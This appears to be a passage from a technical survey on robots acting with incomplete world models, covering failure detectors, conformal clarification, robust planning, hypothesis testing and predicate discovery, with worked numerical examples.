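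In simulation, this robot found the features the person was using, such as the size of a door, even though the experimenters had made irrelevant features, such as the door's colour, correlate with them. With varied deliveries, a robot with a fixed model improved by only a few percentage points, while this one ended up choosing the right level of autonomy in nearly all situations. When it repeated a single delivery, it crossed only one street and never discovered that visibility mattered at crossings. A person who can see that a cup is wet could teach the kitchen robot to be careful with it, but only if the robot already records something that differs between wet and dry cups. Mendoza's search for regions has the same limitation.

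### Detecting failure in learned robot skills

Many robots now act through a learned policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements. Such a policy may have no list of expected effects to check, and it often fails. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks. The general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22 per cent of attempts without special training for the tasks, and the best of five dedicated robot policies succeeded in 19 per cent.

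Researchers have therefore built separate failure detectors. Sentinel, which Christopher Agia and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks for erratic movement and lack of progress. A policy usually plans a short stretch of movement, carries out part of it and plans again, so successive plans overlap. Sharp differences between the overlapping parts show that the robot is behaving erratically. A robot can also do the wrong thing smoothly, so Sentinel also uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. FAIL-Detect, which Chen Xu and colleagues described in 2025, scores how unfamiliar the policy's images and planned movements are. SAFE, from Qiao Gu and colleagues in the same year, learns which patterns in the policy's internal activity precede failure.

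| Detector | Signal | Examples of failure needed? | A case it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Agreement between successive plans, and visible progress | No | A smooth mistake that looks like progress |
| FAIL-Detect | Unfamiliar images or movements | No | A wet cup that looks like any other |
| SAFE | The policy's internal activity | Yes | A failure that the activity does not reflect |
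| TempoWAM | Estimated progress | No | A stall in a task where the same scenes recur |

*Rethink Before You Execute* (Ye, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoWAM, the newest of the four, for world action models, which predict both the robot's next movements and how the scene will change. TempoWAM uses a small network to estimate, from 0 to 1, how much of the task will be complete after the next few movements, and compares the rate of progress with the rate needed to finish on time. Suppose a task usually takes 100 steps and the robot has used 50, with progress at 0.40. It needs to gain 0.6 / 50 = 0.012 per step. If the next ten movements would bring it only to 0.44, the rate is 0.004, a third of what it needs. TempoWAM then discards the remaining movements and has the model generate new ones. In practice, it also applies a correction that adapts to each task.

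The network learns from successful demonstrations and treats the halfway point in time as half the work. This fails when scenes recur. When Ye and colleagues added a reversed copy to each demonstration, every scene appeared twice with different progress labels, and the estimates became useless. Stirring a pot or wiping a table could cause a similar problem.

On a simulated microwave-opening task, TempoWAM raised success from 53 to 83 per cent over 100 trials. On a real robot packing hand cream, success rose from 50 to 63 per cent, but with 30 trials for each method this is a difference of only four successes. Ye and colleagues measured success and the number of calls to the main model, but not how many failures the monitor caught or how often it raised a false alarm. TempoWAM's response to an alarm is also limited, because the new movements come from the same model. If that model was never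 trained on wet cups, it may produce another bad grasp.

As with the rare wet cups earlier, how much an alarm can be trusted also depends on how common failures are. If a detector catches 70 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of successful runs, 93 per cent of its alarms are correct when the policy fails 78 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent are correct when it fails 2 per cent of the time. A detector that seems trustworthy on a hard benchmark could therefore give mostly false alarms once the robot is good enough to use.

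### When a language model asks for help

Robots can also use a language model to plan, by having it propose the next step in words. A request such as "put the cup on the shelf" may be ambiguous, and a language model will readily pick one interpretation. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, decides when the robot should ask a person instead. Suppose there is a blue cup and a red cup on the table:

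1. The language model writes several possible next steps and labels them with letters. KnowNo adds one more option, meaning that none of the others is right.
2. KnowNo asks the model which option is correct and reads the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Say it gives 0.55 to the blue cup, 0.35 to the red one and 0.10 to everything else combined.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose probability is above a threshold. It sets the threshold by conformal prediction, using past requests for which people have marked the right answer. If the right answer had a probability of at least 0.2 in 90 of 99 past requests, a threshold of 0.2 will keep the right answer for about 90 per cent of similar requests.
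4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. Here two are left, so it asks which cup the person means.

As with other uses of conformal prediction, a bad model does not break the guarantee as long as new requests resemble the old ones. It lowers the threshold, so more options survive and the robot asks more questions. (Too many questions can become a problem of their own for the people who answer them.)

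Kaiqu Liang and colleagues proposed introspective planning in 2024 to reduce the unnecessary questions. The method builds a collection of past requests, each with a written explanation of why certain options were right or safe. When a new request arrives, the planner retrieves similar cases and has the language model reason about what is ambiguous before rating the options. The planner can then apply the same conformal step, and with better probabilities, fewer wrong options pass the threshold.

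Both methods mainly address uncertainty about what the person wants. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the scene description is accurate and that the robot can carry out the selected step. With one cup on the table, the model might assign "pick up the cup" a probability of 0.99, and KnowNo would let the robot proceed even if the cup were wet.

A developer could judge whether a plan will succeed by asking the model how confident it is. Barkan, Black and Sourbut tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025). Every model they tested overestimated its chances of completing a task, although most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Those models are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed. A fixed bias is also fairly easy to correct using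 past results. If a model's estimate is 90 per cent whenever the true figure is 60, a developer can lower the estimate to match.

### Shared blind spots

These monitors may all fail in the same situations as the systems they monitor. If a vision network's training images include no glass doors, a monitor trained on those images has no examples of them either. Suppose the vision system makes dangerous errors at 5 per cent of obstacles and the monitor misses 30 per cent of those errors. On average, 1.5 per cent of obstacles remain dangerous, but CPIP's errors were concentrated on unfamiliar-looking causes, so in a building full of them the monitor might miss nearly all the dangerous errors.

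Rabiee and Biswas's method is a partial answer because its training labels come from a second sensor or from later observations, so the monitor can learn about errors that the vision system makes with complete confidence. If all the networks in an ensemble mistake a reflection in a puddle for an obstacle, the ensemble gives no warning. But if a depth camera measures flat ground there, the introspection network can learn from that measurement to predict errors at puddles.

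This reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. The depth camera may be absent in normal operation, and the introspection network then has to detect the danger from the ordinary camera image. Rabiee and Biswas accept that the network is prone to errors on unfamiliar input, and argue that robots can keep such input rare by collecting new training data wherever they work. This helps less on a robot's first visit to a place, before it has collected data there. The two sensors can also share a weakness. Glass, for example, can cause errors in ordinary cameras and many depth sensors. If both give the same wrong distance, the robot labels that estimate as correct and trains its monitor to treat it as reliable.

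Examples of failure help in a similar way. A detector trained only on successes can only flag inputs that look unusual, and a wet cup hardly does. If it is also trained on examples of wet cups slipping, it can learn to treat a shine on the glaze as a warning, even if the planner has no term for wetness. Checks on expected effects can't do this because they are limited to the planner's terms. Collecting these examples requires letting the robot drop some wet cups.

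## Can a planner allow for gaps it already suspects?

The methods so far rely on evidence that something is wrong, such as a failed action or an unfamiliar image, but designers often suspect gaps much earlier. As Nguyen, Sreedharan and Kambhampati point out in *Robust planning with incomplete domain models* (2017), experts cannot guarantee that a model is complete, but they can often mark the parts they doubt. For example, someone writing the kitchen robot's rule for picking up a cup may suspect that the cup has to be dry. The planner can then look for a plan that is likely to work either way, or have the robot find out.

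### Counting the models in which a plan works

*Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (Nguyen, Kambhampati and Do, 2011) lets the designer mark preconditions and effects as "possible". Each possible item is either real or not, so K of them give 2^K candidate models. The robustness of a plan is the total probability of the candidate models in which it reaches the goal. If the models are equally likely, robustness is the share of them in which the plan works.

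Suppose the kitchen robot's designer suspects that picking up a cup requires the cup to be dry, that placing it requires a clear shelf, and that driving requires a tucked-in arm. Each suspicion may be right or wrong, so there are eight candidate models. Currently, the cup is wet, the shelf is cluttered, and the arm is tucked in.

| Candidate model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
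| Picking needs a dry cup | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Placing needs a clear shelf | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Driving needs a tucked arm | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Original plan | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | fails | works | works |
| Plan that dries the cup first | fails | fails | works | works | fails | fails | works | works |

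The original plan violates two of the possible preconditions, so it works only in the two models where neither is real, and its robustness is 2/8. Drying the cup first satisfies one of these preconditions and raises the robustness to 4/8. Clearing the shelf as well would raise it to 8/8.

If the robot has time for only one extra step, the count does not help it choose, because clearing the shelf alone would also give 4/8. The designer can break the tie by giving each suspicion a probability. If the suspicion about the dry cup gets 90 per cent and the one about the clear shelf gets 20 per cent, the original plan has a robustness of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. Clearing the shelf raises this only to 0.1, while drying the cup raises it to 0.8.

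A suspected gap in the model is different from noise. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper may have a fault that prevents it from lifting heavy balls. If the fault is real, every attempt to lift a heavy ball will fail, so planning several attempts doesn't make the plan more robust. A second way of reaching the goal can help, though. In another of their examples, the first of two actions may have an unmet precondition, but the second may achieve the goal by itself. The plan works in six of the eight possible models if a failed action changes nothing, and in four if any failure ruins the whole plan.

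To find robust plans, Nguyen and colleagues represent each suspected model error as a fixed but unknown fact, which makes it part of the hidden state. They use a conformant probabilistic planner, a program that searches for a single sequence of actions with a high enough chance of reaching the goal without any sensing. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (2020) describes a similar search, but it derives the candidate models from examples instead of a designer's marks.

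### The price of a robust plan

Thirty suspicions give more than a billion candidate models, too many for a planner to check one by one. *Planning and Acting in Incomplete Domains* (Weber and Bryce, 2011) describes DeFault, a planner that labels each predicted fact with a formula for the models in which that fact would be false. In the kitchen, the label for on(cup, shelf) would be "picking needs a dry cup, or placing needs a clear shelf". DeFault can count the models that fit this formula, which gives six. To save time, it can instead count the smallest sets of suspicions that would be enough to make the plan fail. Here there are two, each containing one suspicion.

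Weber and Bryce tested several versions of DeFault on four kinds of problem, including grids where the agent may need a bridge to cross and a troll may take its treasure. An optimistic version, which ignored the suspicions, solved 1,751 problems within the 20-minute limit, while the versions that took account of them solved between 1,005 and 1,081. When those versions did find a plan, it was usually better. The plan from the version that counted only single suspicions worked in more candidate models than the optimistic plan 629 times, and in fewer 155 times.

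Weber and Bryce also built an agent, Goalie, that shortens its list of suspected gaps as it acts. If it picks up a wet cup successfully, it can conclude that the cup doesn't need to be dry. If the pick changes nothing, at least one unmet possible precondition must be real, and if dryness is the only candidate, Goalie adds it to the action's known preconditions. This reasoning assumes that an action always works when its preconditions hold. If a jerky finger motor caused the failure, Goalie would learn a requirement that doesn't exist.

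Goalie tended to fail and replan less often with robust plans, and it needed fewer actions on long tasks. But the optimistic planner took less total time on many of the slower problems, sometimes by a factor of ten. This comparison favours the optimistic planner because a failed action in these simulations leaves the world unchanged, whereas a robot that drops a glass can't simply replan.

### Letting the robot test its guesses

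Robust planning relies on somebody to list the suspicions. HUME (Hypothesis-driven Uncertainty-aware Model Expansion), the method behind the microwave example earlier, uses a language model to propose them and has the robot test them on the way to the goal. Xiao and colleagues start by having a language model translate the instruction into a logical goal. The system then looks for terms in the goal that the robot's model lacks. The language model sorts missing predicates into attributes, such as "sugar-free", and effects of actions, such as "hot", and proposes hypotheses that would fill the gaps:

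| Type | Hypothesis | Where the robot can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | There is a drink in the fridge | At the open fridge |
| Attribute | The drink is sugar-free | Anywhere, while holding the drink |
| Effect | The first switch turns off the living room light | In the living room |

HUME adds each hypothesis to the planning problem, along with a verification action. The preconditions of this action describe the situation in which the robot can carry out the test, and its effect is that the hypothesis counts as true. An ordinary planner can therefore fit the tests in among the other steps. To fetch a sugar-free drink, it might produce this plan:

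```
go to the fridge
open the fridge
check that there is a drink
pick up the drink
check that it is sugar-free
go to the table
place the drink
```

Without some incentive, the planner would leave out the checks, since they make the plan longer. HUME therefore gives an ordinary action a cost of 1 but raises this to 10 if the action involves an object with an untested hypothesis. Suppose the robot is at the table with an unchecked drink, and a check costs 1. Putting the drink down immediately costs 10, while checking it first and then putting it down costs 2. The robot can still handle unverified objects at the higher cost, which is necessary because it has to pick up the drink to read the label.

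The planner assumes that every check will succeed. A full plan would also need a branch for each possible failure, and the number of branches would grow quickly. HUME instead deals with a failed check when it happens. It marks the hypothesis as false, adds the result to a history and asks the language model for another hypothesis, and the planner then makes a new plan. The history helps the language model avoid repeating guesses that the robot has already ruled out.

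In one real-world trial, the robot took a can from the fridge, held it up to its camera and found that it was not sugar-free. The language model then proposed the kitchen island. The robot went there, put down the first can, picked up another, confirmed it was the right kind and delivered it. In another trial, the robot pressed a light switch, drove to the living room, saw the light was still on, and went back to try the second switch.

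The microwave shows why an effect can need a test as well. If the robot had trusted its first guess about the button, it would have pressed it four times, and the food would have defrosted for 20 seconds instead of 40. The robot would have pressed the right button the planned number of times and the microwave would have run, so unless the robot read the display, it would have had no sign of the error. This is a silent failure, in which the agent acts on a false belief and doesn't detect the error because it never checks that belief. Because HUME tested the guess, the new plan allowed for eight presses in total. HUME then relied on the corrected figure of 5 seconds per press without testing it again, which would be a mistake on a microwave that switches to larger steps after the first half-minute.

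### How much the tests helped

Xiao and colleagues compared six planners. Three used a formal planning program, and three had a language model, GPT-4.1, write the plan. In each group, one received no hypotheses, one treated its hypotheses as facts, and one treated them as uncertain and planned to test them.

The first set of tasks used a simulated world of blocks and machines. Each machine changed a block, for example by making it hot or wet, and half of the machines had lost their labels. The second set used five simulated houses with an average of 52 objects each, and tasks such as taking a transparent bowl to the countertop. The third used a real robot in a home with a kitchen, living room and meeting room. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed.

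| Planner | Blocks and machines | Simulated houses | Real home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, no hypotheses | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| Language model, hypotheses as facts | 36 | 49 | 27 |
| Language model, hypotheses tested | 69 | 57 | 87 |
| Formal planner, no hypotheses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal planner, hypotheses as facts | 42 | 65 | 27 |
| Formal planner, hypotheses tested | 87 | 82 | 93 |

The formal planner scored zero without hypotheses because its model lacked something the goal required, so it could find no plan. Adding hypotheses made plans possible, but in the real home most of those plans failed until the robot also tested the hypotheses. Testing raised the number of successes from 4 to 14 out of 15 trials per planner. Such a large difference is unlikely to be chance. However, the tasks also gave testing many chances to help, because the home contained three similar drinks, only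 one of them sugar-free, and two remote controls, only one with the required red button. A planner that treated its guesses as facts would put the first remote it found into the cabinet, but testing would have made no difference in a home with one remote.

The experiments also excluded failures like the wet cup's. To compare the planners without interference from clumsy movements, the researchers let the robot retry each grasp or other physical skill until it succeeded. If it dropped something, they reset the scene by hand to the expected outcome. The 93 per cent therefore does not account for the chance that the robot could fail to carry out a sound plan.

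Among the planners that tested hypotheses, most of the remaining failures came from the tests themselves. In one case, the robot picked up a fish burger and the vision-language model identified it as chicken. The robot's grip can cause such errors, because its fingers may cover the label or a remote's red button. A wrong confirmation is arguably worse than no check, since HUME then records the false belief as verified and removes the penalty for relying on it.

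### What HUME takes for granted

HUME's main limitation is that the missing concepts have to appear in the instruction, as the wet cup showed earlier. In the simulated houses, it could check for wetness when the task was to take a wet teal cloth to the countertop, but only because the instruction included the word "wet". Xiao and colleagues suggest that failed actions could also reveal missing concepts, but leave this for future work.

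HUME also doesn't test every hypothesis it proposes. If the language model gives no test condition for a hypothesis, the system treats it as true. For example, the language model's instructions include the hypothesis that a toaster toasts whatever is placed in it, with the test deliberately left blank. Skipping the test saves time when the toaster works, but if the toaster is unplugged, the robot could serve untoasted bread and record the task as complete.

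A hypothesis can only be true, false or unknown, so until the robot checks, assuming that a drink is sugar-free carries the same penalty whether the drink almost certainly is or probably isn't. The penalty also ignores how bad a mistake would be, so it is the same for a plastic cup as for a crystal glass. Xiao and colleagues chose this scheme because language models do not yet give reliably calibrated probabilities for the facts they propose, and because planning with probabilities over long tasks takes too much computation. They acknowledge that it can make the robot too optimistic when a wrong guess is dangerous. For example, a robot might go through an unfamiliar door to test a hypothesis and find that it can't open the door from the other side.

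The method also assumes that the task is possible and that the language model will propose the right hypothesis within a limited number of attempts. If there is no sugar-free drink in the house, the robot keeps searching until it reaches the limit. Xiao and colleagues did not let the language model declare a task impossible, because it might do so too soon.

### Checking what an instruction presupposes

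People also leave out conditions they take for granted. Someone who says "I'm thirsty, pass me the water" assumes there is water in the cup. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a world-state mismatch (WSM) as a case where an instruction relies on a condition that the robot cannot confirm. The system uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to list such conditions and the evidence that would confirm or rule out each one. It then inserts a check before any step in the plan that depends on a doubtful condition.

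If the cup is opaque, the robot lifts it to feel its weight. If it is too light, the robot reports that there is not enough water left and offers to add some or bring another drink. The language model only proposes possible mismatches, and the system drops any that the evidence does not support.

Unlike HUME, this approach does not need the instruction to contain a term missing from the robot's model. To follow "Put the cup on the shelf", the robot must be able to hold the cup, so the language model could in principle list "the cup is dry" as a condition to check. Zhang and colleagues tested only more direct conditions, in ten scenes that included a toy too big for its cup, a container with holes and a room with a "Do Not Disturb" sign.

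The system gave the expected response in 44 of 50 trials, with five trials of each scene. Three people separately judged whether the robot should intervene before its first irreversible action, then settled their disagreements. The system's decisions matched theirs in 86 per cent of trials, compared with 42 per cent for the language model without any evidence and 10 per cent for a method that reacted only after something had visibly gone wrong. The last figure was bound to be low because that method cannot intervene before a failure. Nearly all the scenes had a problem built in, so the experiment provides little information about how often the system would interrupt a harmless request.

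Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the system depends on outside evidence, such as a smart light that reports whether it is on. They gave the language model written descriptions of six scenes, with and without this evidence. It identified the mismatch in 58 of 60 trials with the evidence and 10 of 60 without it. The high score is unsurprising because the written evidence often came close to stating the answer (for example, that the light was already off). The low score is more informative because it suggests that listing the right assumption helps little if the robot cannot test it.

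### When is a check worth making?

Every check takes time, mostly to move the robot. On the real robot in Xiao and colleagues' experiments, planning took 7.6 per cent of the task time. In the simulated houses, when the formal planner treated hypotheses as facts, its successful routes were on average about 77 per cent as efficient as the shortest possible route. When it tested them, the average was about 71 per cent. Part of that drop may come from harder tasks that the planner completed only when it tested its hypotheses.

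A check is worth making if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the time it takes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the can in the robot's hand is an ordinary drink, and checking the label takes 10 seconds. If a mistake only means a 100-second trip to exchange the can, skipping the check loses 5 seconds on average, so the robot should skip it. If the drink is for someone with diabetes, the designer might treat a mistake as equivalent to losing an hour. Skipping the check then loses the equivalent of 180 seconds on average, so the robot should check the label. If the check misses one wrong can in five, it still prevents an average loss of 144 seconds, but in one delivery in a hundred the robot will bring a wrong can that it has recorded as verified.

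Checking everything is rarely practical. If a plan depends on 20 independent assumptions, each 99 per cent likely to be true, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one is false. Testing them all at 10 seconds each would add more than three minutes to every errand. To save time, the robot can skip checks on assumptions whose failure it would notice anyway. If the shelf is full, the robot will find out when it tries to put the cup down, and it can usually recover. But without a check, it won't notice that it has delivered the wrong drink. Tests in advance are therefore most useful for errors the robot wouldn't notice or couldn't undo.

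Making an assumption true is sometimes faster than testing it. If wiping a cup takes 5 seconds and inspecting it for water takes 10, the robot should wipe every cup that might be wet. Robust planning can find this solution, since drying the cup makes the plan work whether or not the suspected precondition is real. HUME's verification actions only gather information, so they would not include wiping the cup.

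All these calculations depend on the list of suspected gaps, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that the true model is one of the candidates. Suppose the kitchen robot's designer suspected the shelf and the arm but never thought of water. There would be four candidate models, and a plan that cleared the shelf would work in all of them. The planner would give that plan a robustness of 1, even though the cup would slip when wet.

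## How can an agent discover a feature it has no name for?

If a robot's designer never thought of water, the robot can't identify water as the cause of a failure, but its records may still contain traces of water's effects. If the model's state were complete, earlier events would not help to predict an action's outcome once the current state was known, so if they do help, the state leaves something out. The robot can therefore test for state aliasing, in which the model represents different situations as the same state, without knowing what is missing.

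### Testing whether history matters

Suppose the kitchen robot has tried to pick up 40 cups from the table. It had brought them there by tray, half from the shelf and half from the dishwasher. The symbolic state before every pick was the same: at(table), on(cup, table), hand-empty.

| Where the cup came from | Picks | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 20 | 19 |
| Dishwasher | 20 | 10 |

If the cups' origin made no difference, both groups would have the same underlying success rate, and the best estimate of it would be 29/40, or 72.5 per cent. The test compares the observed difference with the difference that chance would typically produce:

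```
observed difference   0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45
typical by chance     √(0.725 × 0.275 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 0.141
z                     0.45 / 0.141 = 3.2
```

Chance alone would produce a z this far from zero about once in 700 times. (The formula is approximate for such small groups, and an exact calculation gives about once in 300.)

However, the robot has no reason to compare the shelf with the dishwasher in particular. It would have to search its records for any history that makes a difference. With ten possible actions, there are 10 possibilities for the last action, 100 for the last two and 1,000 for the last three. At the usual threshold of 1.96, an irrelevant history passes the test 5 per cent of the time, so testing 100 of them would produce about five false discoveries. A simple remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests. For 100 histories, this raises the threshold to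 about 3.5, which the dishwasher result does not reach. For 1,000 histories, the threshold is about 4.1.

More data can help show whether the difference is due to chance. If the robot makes another 20 picks from each group and the rates stay the same, z rises to 4.5, which is high enough even when testing 1,000 histories. The robot could also use the first 40 picks to choose the most promising history, then test only that history, using only new picks and the usual threshold of 1.96.

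Passing the test does not show that water is the cause, because cups from the dishwasher may also be hot or have a different shape. A new predicate such as from-dishwasher(cup) would be a useful stand-in, since the planner could then prefer cups from the shelf, but it would be misleading for cups that had dried overnight.

Failures that nothing in the history predicts are harder to interpret. If a quarter of all picks fail, wherever the cups came from, the finger motor may be jerky, or people may be rinsing cups at random while the robot is in another room. When the robot tries each cup only once, both causes produce the same records. Trying the same cup again would help tell them apart, because one slip makes a second more likely only if the cause is water.

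### Splitting states that look the same

*Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* (McCallum, 1993) describes a learning agent that uses this kind of test. The agent starts with too few internal states and splits them as it learns. For each state, it keeps a separate record for each way of arriving there. From each record it calculates a confidence interval for the future reward that follows each action, with later rewards counting for less. If two records give intervals for the same action that do not overlap, the agent splits the state into copies that it can treat differently.

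In the cup example, suppose a successful pick earns 1 point and a slip earns nothing. The 95 per cent intervals for the average score are then roughly 0.76 to 0.99 for cups from the shelf and 0.30 to 0.70 for cups from the dishwasher. The intervals don't overlap, so the agent would split "cup on the table" into two states.

The agent splits a state only when doing so helps it predict reward ("utile" means useful). If cups from the dishwasher also tended to be blue, the agent would distinguish cups by colour only if colour affected the reward. Innes and colleagues similarly keep the model as simple as the evidence allows.

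An alternative is to treat the last few observations as part of the state. McCallum's *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* explains why a fixed number of observations works badly. With ten possible observations, remembering the last three gives 1,000 combinations, and the agent has to learn what to do in each. If the memory is too short, the agent still can't tell aliased states apart. Most tasks also need more memory at some steps than at others.

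*Instance-Based Utile Distinctions for Reinforcement Learning with Hidden State* (McCallum, 1995) solved this with a tree of past observations and actions. The first branch depends on the latest observation, the next on the action before it, and so on. The agent extends a branch only where a statistical test indicates that a longer memory would reveal differences in reward that are not just noise. In one test, the agent had to navigate hallways using only four bits of sensor data, so many places looked identical. The tree grew deep only for the places where the agent needed a longer memory. McCallum's dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning with Selective Perception and Hidden State*, extended the method to choose which parts of a detailed observation to use as well as how far back to look, and applied it to simulated highway driving.

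Innes and Lascarides object that these agents only refine an existing state space and cannot add an unforeseen variable or action. The new states are also hard to reuse. An agent that has learned to distinguish a wet cup on the table from a dry one has learned nothing about wet bowls. A planner needs a predicate, which can apply to any object of the right type.

### Inventing a predicate from a failure

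Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues (2025), in *SkillWrapper*, describe a robot that starts with a set of skills and no predicates at all. Unlike HUME, which relies on the instruction to name the missing concept, SkillWrapper looks for contradictions in the robot's experience. It asks for a new predicate in two situations:

- The same skill has succeeded once and failed once, although the model predicted success both times.
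- The same skill has succeeded once and failed once, but the changes look identical in the model's vocabulary.

The wet cup is an example of the first. SkillWrapper would give a vision-language model the images from a successful pick and a slip, and prompt it for a predicate that distinguishes them. If the shine on the glaze is visible, the answer might be "the cup is wet". The vision-language model then judges whether the predicate was true in each stored image. SkillWrapper keeps the predicate only if adding it makes the rules fit the whole record of successes and failures well enough.

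This last check matters because any two images differ in many ways. Suppose the proposed predicate is "the handle points left", which is true half the time and has nothing to do with slipping. It fits the two picks that suggested it. By luck, it would fit one more pick half the time, but eight more only once in 256 times. However, Yang and colleagues assume that a skill always has the same result in the same state. If one wet cup in five didn't slip, even the correct predicate wouldn't fit every pick. The designer would then have to accept predicates that don't fit every pick, which would let in more false ones.

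Yang and colleagues tested SkillWrapper in a simulated kitchen with five skills and six objects. The easy problems needed at most 7 steps and the hard ones at most 15. Others were impossible, so the correct response was to find no plan. The table shows the percentage of each type of problem that the robot got right.

| Source of the predicates | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human expert, who also wrote the rules | 81 | 58 | 100 |
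| The simulator's built-in predicates | 79 | 22 | 42 |
| SkillWrapper | 74 | 40 | 100 |
| SkillWrapper with random practice | 4 | 0 | 100 |
| A vision-language model given all the images at once | 23 | 2 | 63 |

The last row used the same vision-language model, GPT-5, and the same way of collecting data as SkillWrapper, so most of the benefit seems to come from showing the model contradictory pairs. The choice of what to practice also matters. SkillWrapper chooses sequences that combine skills in new ways and that it predicts will produce a mix of successes and failures. When it practiced at random instead, it learned almost nothing, and its perfect score on the impossible problems means little because it rarely found a plan for any problem.

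The simulator's predicates can describe every state unambiguously, yet they did worse than SkillWrapper's on the hard problems. A vocabulary can therefore be complete without being convenient for writing rules. For example, "nothing is on top of the cup" follows from the positions of all the other objects, but a simple rule can use that fact as a precondition only if the fact has its own predicate.

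Yang and colleagues prove that once SkillWrapper has resolved every contradictory pair, its model agrees with the outcome of every skill the robot has tried. With more practice, the average error shrinks towards zero, provided that the vision-language model labels the images correctly and a correct model is among the candidates. Since SkillWrapper evaluates each predicate from an image of the current scene, it would miss a feature that only the history reveals. For example, it couldn't distinguish a wet cup from a dry one if the water didn't show in the images, while McCallum's test could still distinguish them by whether the cup had been in the dishwasher.

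### From recovery to prevention

Li, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Recover, Discover, Plan*, add a step before inventing the predicate: the robot first learns how to recover from the failure. In one example, a simulated robot can't pick up a hammer because the drawer containing it is closed. The system, ReSYNC, proceeds as follows:

1. It creates many similar failures by moving the drawer around in the simulator.
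2. By trial and error, the robot learns a movement that leads to a state from which its planner can finish the task. Here, the movement is pulling the drawer open.
3. ReSYNC looks for a predicate that describes what the movement achieved, and adds it to the planner's rules.

The third step is ambiguous if the robot has only opened drawers to reach hammers. "The drawer is open" and "the hammer is in an open drawer" fit the data equally well, but only the first helps the robot put something else into a drawer. ReSYNC therefore creates more scenes where the two differ, such as an open drawer with no hammer in it. In a task of carrying cargo across ice and mud, ReSYNC solved 76 per cent of the first set of new problems, while a version that learned its predicates only from the original recoveries solved 44 per cent.

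The predicate lets the planner prevent the failure. In the first set of new drawer problems, ReSYNC succeeded 96 per cent of the time. A robot that could recover after a failure, but had no new predicates, succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent on problems like those it trained on. Across all four simulated settings, ReSYNC averaged 70 per cent on new problems. Some failures also can't be undone. When a real robot arm inserted Lego blocks into a tower, it had to reposition a trapped block before the insertion, because it couldn't do so after a failed attempt.

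ReSYNC builds its predicates from quantities the robot already records, such as the drawer's position, so it can't discover "wet" unless one of those quantities depends on water. Mendoza's search for regions has the same limitation. Li and colleagues also assume that the robot can detect a failure and identify the object responsible, and that a person has arranged training tasks that expose the failures.

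New predicates can also become unreliable as the robot learns more. In one case, a newly learned skill for pushing a block out of the way also nudged a drawer into positions that the classifier for "open" had not been trained on. On a block-stacking task, retraining the old classifiers at each stage raised success on new problems from 47 to 84 per cent.

Other systems use a similar approach with different evidence. *ExoPredicator* (2025) gives a language model the record of a plan that should have achieved the goal but did not, then has the model propose a small set of new predicates and write a program that checks whether each one is true. *VisualPredicator* (2024) chooses the smallest set of predicates whose rules would allow each skill in situations where it has succeeded and forbid it where it has failed.

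Sometimes the existing vocabulary is enough and only a rule is missing. Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, give the example of a robot that can't reach a table because a door is closed. The robot first excludes the table from its general rule for reaching places. After it has reached the table with the door open, it learns a separate rule with open(door) as a precondition. They tested the method on a simulated arm with five changes to a pick-and-place task, such as locking a door or switching off the light. Their method had the highest final success rate after each of the five changes and adapted fastest after four of them, while an agent that learned only by trial and error never succeeded in 500,000 steps. The new method still needed tens of thousands of steps, and it would not help with a wet cup because it reuses the existing predicates.

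### Will a missing action ever turn up?

A robot that can tell wet cups from dry ones may still have no action in its model for drying a cup with a towel. Halpern and colleagues studied an agent that looks for missing actions by taking a special "explore" action. Let D(t) be the chance that the t-th exploration reveals a useful action, given that one remains to be found and the previous t − 1 explorations found nothing. The researchers found that if no single exploration is certain to succeed, the agent can learn to act near-optimally exactly when the sum D(1) + D(2) + D(3) + … grows without limit.

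| D(t) | Sum | Not found after 10 tries | After 1,000 tries | However long it tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(t + 1)² | Finite | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/(t + 1) | Unlimited | 9% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Always 1 in 100 | Unlimited | 90% | 0.004% | 0% |

The first row is an example that Halpern and colleagues work out. The chance of finding nothing in t tries is (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)), which never falls below one half however long the agent explores, because the chance of success drops so quickly from one try to the next. This remains true even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring.

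The sum also determines how long learning takes. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, restate the result that an agent can learn in polynomial time only if the sum over T tries grows at least as fast as a multiple of the logarithm of T. The second and third rows of the table meet this condition.

The agent must also decide when to stop exploring. Halpern and colleagues' algorithm, URMAX, explores in each state until the sum of D(t) reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. For 100 states and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the sum must reach about 9. This takes 899 explorations in each state if D(t) is always 1 in 100, and about 12,200 if D(t) is 1/(t + 1).

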